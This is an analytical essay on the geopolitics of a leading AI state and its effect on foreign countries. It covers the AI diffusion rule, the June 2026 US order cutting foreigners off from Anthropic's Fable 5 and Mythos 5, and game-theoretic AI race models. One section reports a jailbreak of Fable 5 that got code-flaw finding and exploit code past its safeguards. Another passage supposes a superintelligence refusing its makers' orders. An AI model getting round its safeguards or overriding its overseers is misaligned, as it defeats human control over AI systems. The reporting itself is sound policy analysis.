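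Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also narrow. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" for defence, but that AI was not yet reliable enough to run them and Anthropic would not put American soldiers and civilians at risk. Foreigners would benefit from this refusal only until the technology improved.

There are good reasons to treat surveillance at home differently from surveillance abroad. A government can arrest its own residents, tax them and take away their livelihoods, and it usually has much less power over people abroad. Mass surveillance at home could also destroy the democracy that keeps the government in check. But the first reason weakens as a state gains power over foreigners. A leading state that could cut off a person's AI, bank account and job from thousands of miles away would have some of the power over them that their own government has.

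President Trump responded to Anthropic's position by ordering the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). The company, the Pentagon and the president were all American, and so were the voters and courts that could hold them to account. Foreigners could try to influence the outcome as customers or through their own governments, but they had no formal say.

### The choice between an American and a Chinese AGI

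The April 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is a useful collection of arguments about which state a non-citizen should prefer to lead. The commenters were not necessarily experts, and they disagreed about almost everything.

Supporters of an American lead argued first that elections, courts, a free press and independent organisations might stop someone in the United States from using early AGI to seize power. Several commenters doubted these checks would survive superintelligence, because whoever controlled it could overpower their fellow citizens too. Others thought the Trump administration was already eroding them. One sceptic from outside both countries said the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump within four years.

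Elections help foreigners indirectly because a new government can reverse a bad policy, though it can also reverse a good one. One commenter had expected the United States to support its traditional allies even after it became vastly more powerful, but added that this "was obvious last year and no longer obvious". A defender of China replied that the Party has its own checks, including rival factions and the risk of popular revolt. Those checks also protect Chinese people much more than anyone else.

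The argument from transparency applies more directly to foreigners, who need to know if a dangerous system is being built. One commenter expected fewer public warnings from a Chinese project because China suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. Another replied that the top AI companies publish little wherever they are. Evidence since then suggests that American developers are more open. METR has published assessments from inside Anthropic, though with redactions, and no Chinese developer is known to have given outsiders similar access.

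On the treatment of minorities, critics of China cited its repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and its actions in Tibet and Hong Kong. Uyghurs' Chinese citizenship did not protect them, which should worry foreigners, who don't have it. Critics of the United States replied by citing its destruction of Native American peoples and its detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. One commenter argued that people in almost every country have relatives in America who would speak up for that country, but this has not given foreigners equal protection under Section 702, a US surveillance law.

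Some commenters expected China to share AI's wealth more fairly, given its socialist ideology and Xi Jinping's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality. Others replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to invest in industry, and that American politics could change quickly if AI took voters' jobs. Very little of this helps a non-citizen choose between the two countries, because both sides mostly discussed what a government would give its own people.

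How the United States and China have acted abroad is more relevant. One commenter credited the United States with "historically preferring to pretend it isn't ruling the world" and leaving most countries alone even when it had extreme military dominance. Others said it had caused far more deaths than China in recent years and had spied on allied leaders. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has never had America's ability to use force around the world, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with AGI.

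Another argument was that an American AGI might try to reform other societies, because Americans tend to believe that their values apply to everyone. A Chinese AGI might let other countries live by their own philosophies as long as they posed no threat. But a belief in universal rights is also a reason to care about foreigners at all.

Several commenters went further and said that Chinese culture cares less about outsiders. Another commenter replied by citing the political scientist Christian Welzel's 2011 analysis of surveys from 87 countries. In it, Japan ranked above the United States and Britain in support for values such as personal autonomy and gender equality, and the gap between East and West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and other measures of development. The analysis does not directly measure concern for foreigners, but it is a good reason to compare institutions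 rather than civilisations.

The argument resumed on LessWrong in June 2026 with a new point in China's favour, that a party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong motive to stop AI from escaping human control. Those who favoured the United States could still point to its larger community of safety researchers.

A non-citizen has some reason to prefer an American lead, mainly because outsiders can learn more about what is happening there and because its governments change. This preference should be weaker than an American's. It also matters less in practice than the discussion's title suggests because, as one commenter noted, the realistic choice is often between a Chinese AGI arriving 3 to 6 months after the American one and one arriving 6 to 12 months after it.

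### Whether a rich foreigner could still be unfree

In a scenario Forethought imagines, the United States outgrows every other economy but designs its superintelligence never to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The citizens of those countries could be "very rich absolutely" and live without American interference.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom suggests that this might not be enough. As *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes the theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at its own discretion and without having to answer for it. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as they please, but only because the master allows it. For Pettit, freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

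Pettit's view of freedom differs from the more familiar one, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, that people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct them. Pettit holds that power can change behaviour without any interference. A slave learns what the master likes and acts accordingly. Similarly, a German newspaper that relied on American AI might drop a story that could anger the US government, even though nobody had threatened the paper.

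Pettit's theory also explains why a person might object more to a foreign government that leaves them alone than to their own government, which taxes them. Germans can vote their government out and challenge it in court. They could do neither to a US government that controlled superintelligence. If the German government also needed US permission for its main decisions, Germans' votes at home would matter less too. Hamilton notes that republican theorists, who share this view of freedom, have given similar reasons for protecting states from domination.

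The answer changes if the superintelligence really would refuse an order to interfere, because the United States would then be unable to dominate, rather than merely promising not to. But Forethought concedes that this would require Americans to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Americans and foreigners would then both live under a system that neither could overrule. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will of their own. This is plausible for software that scores loan applications, but much less so for a superintelligence that decides which of its makers' orders to refuse.

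Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's starting point and argue that freedom depends on actual and likely interference. A slave who must flatter a master to avoid interference is already less free, because they cannot both speak their mind and be left alone. But if there is no chance that the master will interfere, Carter and Kramer hold that the master's power alone does not make the slave less free. On this view, the mere existence of the leading state's power matters much less to foreigners' freedom than how likely that state is to interfere.

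Ordinary experience gives this reply some support. The United States could already do enormous damage to Canada, which has no nuclear weapons, but most people would call Canadians free. Pettit can answer that the United States would still lose trade, allies and reputation if it interfered, so its power over Canada is checked. A state with superintelligence might face hardly any such losses. The disagreement about Canada is therefore partly about how well the existing checks restrain the United States.

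Wealth may also matter more than freedom from domination, especially to people who have little of either. A poor farmer in Bangladesh has almost no influence over the American government now, and often not much over their own. If AI gave the farmer's family good medicine, enough food and ten times the income, they would probably be better off even if the American government became more powerful. A German would gain less from extra income and has more political influence to lose. Pettit's objection is therefore more persuasive for citizens of rich democracies than for the world's poorest people.

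The difficulty with this reply is that the wealth and the restraint both have to last. Suppose each new American presidential term had only a one-in-twenty chance of bringing in a government that used its power to exploit foreigners. Over twelve terms, or 48 years, the chance of at least one such government would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent.

The figure of one in twenty is only an illustration. A later president might undo the damage, but with superintelligence, the first government to abuse its power might be able to keep any later one from replacing it. So even people who care only about being rich and left alone would have reason to want some check on the leading state.

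## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from frontier models?

The United States has twice announced limits on AI exports that applied to its allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the number of AI chips that most countries could buy. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The caps never took effect and the ban lasted 18 days, but both are evidence of how a leading state might treat friendly countries that depend on its AI.

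### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule a week before it left office. The administration wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails" (White House, 2025) while keeping advanced chips from China and other adversaries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The examples below come mainly from *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, and from Euronews (2025).

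| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | None |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Israel, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Bottom | China and other "countries of concern" | Existing ban, with further restrictions |

The caps on middle-tier countries had large exceptions. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A company based in one of these countries could apply for trusted status, which would let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The caps also gave Washington something to bargain with, because a government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security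 with American ones.

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, including every country that had joined since 2004. Members of the European Parliament objected that this split the EU's single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Poland faced limits on chip imports that neighbouring Germany did not. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission protested in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

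Poland, a NATO ally, was using less than 10 percent of its new limit. Its deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, accepted that the cap would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next (Notes from Poland, 2025). He was more worried about long-term planning, given what he called the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions (CIJ Europe, *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning*). Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had run a state-funded AI research centre, concluded that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

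The Trump administration cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. One reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, promised a replacement. Thirteen months later, the department barred the citizens of every other country, including those in the rule's top tier, from Anthropic's best models.

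### Mythos and the directive of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them. In April 2026 the company gave an early version to about 50 organisations, for defensive work only, through its Project Glasswing programme. The early partners included Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026).

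Foreign institutions waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for access to the model. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in some 15 partner countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was due to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

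A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners, and put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It exempted citizens and lawful residents of the United States, a distinction similar to the one in Section 702, the surveillance law.

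Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many companies build Anthropic's models into their own software, and their foreign staff may use a model without having an account with Anthropic.

### The reported jailbreak

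The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order in a letter to Amodei. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found it. A foreign intelligence service that could get around the safeguards might use Fable 5 to attack American computers.

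Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept this ability out of China.

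Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others agreed with it. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading. However, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic had also spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it had little reason to be surprised when officials took a reported gap in the safeguards seriously. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

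Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its statement contained no objection to treating Americans and foreigners differently.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but applied the order to Canadians and Japanese too. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The diffusion rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration had cancelled it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points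 out. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic complied within hours because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and a court case would have taken much longer. A foreign government relying on American law to protect its access would have had the same problem.

### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

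On 26 June, OpenAI announced its new GPT-5.6 models but gave access only to about 20 partner organisations, which it did not name (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI said it limited access at the US government's request (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It described the step as temporary and complained that such a process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". Winter-Levy goes further, saying the government barred a public release. Unlike the order to Anthropic, this restriction was not based on nationality, and it shut out nearly all Americans too.

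Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when the remaining Mythos partners, American and foreign, could regain access to that model.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It published no similar commitments to the governments of Britain, France or Japan, whose citizens had also lost access.

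### How European politicians reacted

Politicians in France, where a presidential election was due in 2027, reacted most strongly. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Gabriel Attal, the candidate of President Macron's party, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026).

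Al Carns, Britain's former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that access to the best models had become central to defence because drones and cyber security depend on them.

The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about what to do. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Aura Salla, from Finland, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Christakis, a law professor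 at Grenoble, replied that European banks and hospitals need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The practical damage was probably small. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, noted at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and about as capable as Fable 5, that open models were only months behind, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thought the shock came from experiencing a dependence that "we have always known, but never really felt" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

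The European Commission and Canada were worried about dependence before the shutdown, and both had already announced policies to address it. The Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, which aims in part to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Canada had published a national AI strategy that promised alliances with like-minded countries and more choice of AI tools. The shutdown may have increased support for these plans.

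### Was the order aimed at allies?

Several French politicians called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis makes the best case that it was not, arguing that officials wanted the models offline and singled out foreigners only because the law let them. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. On this account, when the company refused, they turned to export controls because that was the legal power they could use most quickly. These controls apply to foreigners, and the government had no comparably quick way to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

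Some American commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that punishment was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon.

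Neither explanation involves a plan to dominate other countries. A government that cut off access to pressure its allies would normally demand something for restoring it, and Washington is not known to have done so. The diffusion rule is better evidence of deliberate pressure. Officials designed it over months, chose which allies to put in the middle tier, and offered more chips to governments that aligned their policies with those of the United States. But the rule still let most countries buy far more chips than they were using, so it is weak evidence of a wish to dominate them.

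Allies' access is still not secure, because the American government may bar foreigners again if that is the quickest way to stop a dangerous model, even when it has no quarrel with them. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build them, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the government would face much less pressure at home to reverse it.

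### Whether allies gained any guarantee

The US government kept the power it had used. Kessler told Congress that no review by other departments had been necessary, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For the time being, he pointed to an executive order that President Trump had issued on 2 June, ten days before the directive. Under the order, developers can voluntarily show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Those partners could include foreign organisations, but American officials would help decide which ones.

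The United States did not exempt Britain, although testers at the British institute had helped make the American model Fable 5 safer. Christakis criticises Washington for neither consulting its allies nor giving them notice, so Britain apparently had no warning either. Britain also had no assurance that its hospitals could keep using the model.

A guarantee could be tiered access, which would promise allied governments the best models even when the public cannot have them. In October 2026, Winter-Levy still described this as something allies and American companies might lobby for, and expected restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress sped up. Allies can also seek their own leverage, for instance through their role in the chip supply chain.

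## How could fear of subordination weaken cooperation on AI safety?

A government that expects another country to win the AI race, and expects to be at the winner's mercy afterwards, could weaken safety cooperation in five ways. It could cut back on safety to catch up, steal the leader's models, refuse inspection, reject safety rules because it sees them as a way to keep it behind, or attack the leader before it wins. A rival such as China could do all five. An ally such as Japan or Germany would probably only refuse inspection or reject rules, but that could still matter a great deal, because a limit on frontier AI would be hard to check without allies' help.

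### Cutting safety to catch up

Safety work slows a developer down. Tests delay releases, and research on controlling models uses people and chips that could otherwise help build stronger ones. A state that is behind can gain time by skipping this work, and a state that is ahead may skip it too if it sees its lead shrinking.

Whether building a superintelligence looks reasonable to a government, despite the risk, depends on how it compares losing control of AI with losing to a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than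 20. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials could come to reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Only states that can build frontier AI can try to catch up by skipping safety tests. Japan could not, because it lacks the computing power. It is also unclear whether China is doing this. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, which is odd for a government in an all-out race. They worry that American talk of a race could draw China into one.

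A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also made unsafe choices more often than players who were ahead.

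These findings are suggestive at best. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The setback in the experiment also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control would affect everyone. The players were also individuals, who did not have to answer to generals or voters.

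### Stealing models and refusing inspection

Stealing a model's weights is much cheaper than training a model of the same quality. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep out a capable intelligence service, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A thief would get a powerful model without the people who know how it fails. The leader, knowing that it could suddenly lose its lead, would have less reason to use any of that lead to work on safety. It would also want to keep foreign researchers away from its models, which would make joint testing harder.

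Allies have less reason to steal, because they can usually buy access and would risk losing it if the leader caught them. That could change if the leader often cut off their access, as the United States did in June 2026.

Inspection is difficult even between states that want an agreement. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control treaties are so rare. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. An inspector who counts the chips in a Chinese data centre also learns where the building is and perhaps what military work goes on there. The more a state fears domination, the more it will value such secrets.

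Katzke and Futerman think that states could inspect superintelligence projects more easily than AI in general. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites and other outside monitoring can already detect. A state could also keep the chips that train frontier models apart from those that run its military systems, so that inspectors could examine the training chips without seeing the military ones. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

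Allies could refuse inspection too. To find out where chips went, inspectors might need the order books of Dutch and Taiwanese companies or access to data centres in Malaysia. A government that already felt too dependent on Washington might not want to give American officials such detailed information about its industry, even for a good purpose.

### Reading safety rules as a way to lock in the leader

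In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead, so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor resist the terms afterwards. The proposal also makes an earlier agreement harder to reach. It looks to Beijing like a plan to win first and write the rules later, and any American offer of limits has to overcome that suspicion.

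The suspicion is partly justified, because many rules would both reduce risk and protect the leader's position. A freeze on new computing power would slow dangerous research, but it would also preserve America's roughly seven-to-one lead over China in computing power. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would stop criminals from removing the safeguards, and it would also deprive other countries of the only models that nobody can take away from them.

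This is the route most likely to affect allies. A US security rule had already put Poland in a lower tier than Germany, and French politicians from left to right had described American control over AI models as a threat to their country. Governments with that experience might demand exemptions from a safety agreement, or sign it and barely enforce it. They cannot tell from a rule's text whether its sponsor cares more about safety or about staying ahead. A better test is whether the leading state would accept limits on itself, such as cancelling a planned data centre or delaying its next model.

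Leading states have the same suspicion of their rivals. The American Enterprise Institute insists that China match any American slowdown because it worries that a safety measure would make the United States lose its lead. However, the United States can stop a rule it dislikes, which Poland usually cannot do.

### Preventive attack

A state that cannot catch up might attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing makes this a real danger. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. Without starting an all-out war, it could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game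 about advanced AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Protecting American AI research from theft could make a Chinese attack more likely, because China may see force as its only option if it cannot keep pace by stealing the research. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short post on LessWrong, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. A government that fears acting too late might therefore act too early.

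There are strong reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not stop a project. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. A preventive attack is probably the least likely of the five reactions, but it would do by far the most damage.

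Allies would have no reason to attack the leader, but an attack by others could still harm them. The chip factories that an attacker would want to destroy are mostly in Taiwan, and some of the leader's data centres may be in friendly countries. Fear of an attack would hurt cooperation even if none came, because a state that expected strikes on its data centres would not want to tell inspectors where those centres were.

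### Enmity in the first model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the standard mathematical model of the idea that hostility makes AI less safe. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

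Enmity, which also ranges from 0 to 1, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), an enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

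Suppose the lead is 0.2. If enmity is 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the winner takes every precaution, because the second team no longer cares enough about losing to take the risks that would threaten the winner's lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams and extra information can each increase the danger. But an enmity of 1 makes total defeat exactly as bad as a disaster, and no outcome in their model can be worse. A government might well consider human extinction much worse than American or Chinese rule, and a newer model includes this possibility.

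### A model in which states can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is under control. A state that wins by racing might lose control. Each state values the possible results as follows:

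- A safe victory is worth 1.
- A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − W.
- Uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C to both states.

W, the winner's advantage, depends on how hostile the states are, how much the loser benefits from the winner's technology, and how quickly victory leads to military power. It ranges from 0, where a state does not mind losing, to 1, where losing is worth nothing. Roussel and colleagues associate the high end of this scale with "geopolitical subordination".

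C is the harm from uncontrolled AI relative to a safe victory. When W is 1, total defeat is worth 0, so C measures how much worse than total defeat a catastrophe would be. An official who believed in "Better dead than Red" would set C at or below 0. The physicist Arthur Compton would have set it extremely high. When he considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

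If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1.

Here s is the level of safety when racing, and P is the state's chance of winning if both states act alike. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. The higher σ is, the less a state gains by racing, because speed has less effect on who wins.

Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, so a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. B is 1.5 when σ is 0.1.

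Two evenly matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they act alike. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82 percent. It therefore gains 32 percentage points in its chance of winning, and each victory is better than a defeat by W. In return it accepts a 12 percent chance of catastrophe (15 percent of 82 percent), which would cost it both its victory, worth 1, and C. It should pause if

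0.123 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.318 × W.

When W is 1, C has to be at least 1.59. This means the state must see catastrophe as worse than total defeat by a margin at least 1.59 times as large as the margin by which it prefers victory to total defeat.

It is much harder to justify pausing while the rival races. The condition is then

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1,

which gives a threshold of about 8.9 when W is 1. A state that pauses alone reduces its chance of winning from 50 percent to 18 percent. It reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 12 percent, because the rival will probably win with unsafe AI. It gives up most of its chance of victory for very little extra safety.

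The table shows how these results change with W. The last two rows, from the same model, show the confidence a state needs in its rival before it pauses and the position of a state that is far behind.

| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 | W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C needed to pause if an equal rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.81 | below zero |
| C needed to pause if an equal rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Confidence that an equal rival will pause, if C is 2 | 79% | 42% | none needed |
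| C needed to pause if the leader pauses, for a state with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

When W is 1 and the states are equal, both race if C is below 1.59, and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome can be stable, because each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause and to race if it does not. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

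The problem is different when one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader will pause whatever the other state does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will race, because the leader's pause gives it the best chance to overtake. Fear of subordination therefore does the most harm in the state that is behind, which also has the most reason to be afraid.

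These thresholds depend heavily on guesses. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the first threshold would rise from 1.59 to 2.9. If σ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would fall to 0.76, about as far as it falls when W drops to 0.7. Nobody knows the value of C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, citing opinion polls, experts' warnings and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern about loss of control, but a government that has become more worried about catastrophe can still fear losing more.

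### What a believed guarantee would change

If the loser could count on keeping its independence and receiving some of the benefits, losing would be less bad and W would be lower. Roussel and colleagues find that a lower W makes a pause easier, but they do not discuss guarantees to the loser. Because subordination is part of what W measures, it is natural to extend their finding and infer that such guarantees would make states more willing to pause.

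The effect could be large. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the first threshold. At a W of 0.3, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too, even if C is zero, because a catastrophe would still destroy the victory it was racing for. Guarantees would also make verification easier. With C at 2, a state that expects total subordination needs to be 79 percent sure that its rival has paused. A state with a W of 0.7 needs to be only 42 percent sure, so less reliable inspections could be enough to keep it from racing.

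Each state's threshold depends on its own W. An American guarantee to China would make China more willing to pause, but it would not reduce American fears of a Chinese victory. Both governments would have to offer guarantees and believe each other's.

Bova and colleagues used Armstrong's model to reach a similar result for companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that the losers value as highly as winning, enmity effectively falls by half and the winner's safety doubles, up to its maximum. The main weakness they identify is that a company with such profits might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break its promise. It would be even harder to hold a state with superintelligence to its promise, and a promise does not change W if the loser does not believe it.

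Even without any guarantee, W might also be lower than governments fear. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning would allow complete domination of the losers. China's nuclear weapons are one reason to think it would not.

### Other models of the same choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model for RAND. Two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Let V₁ be the value of reaching AGI first, V₂ the value of coming second, and x the chance that a country still gets there first if it develops normally while the other accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

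(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c.

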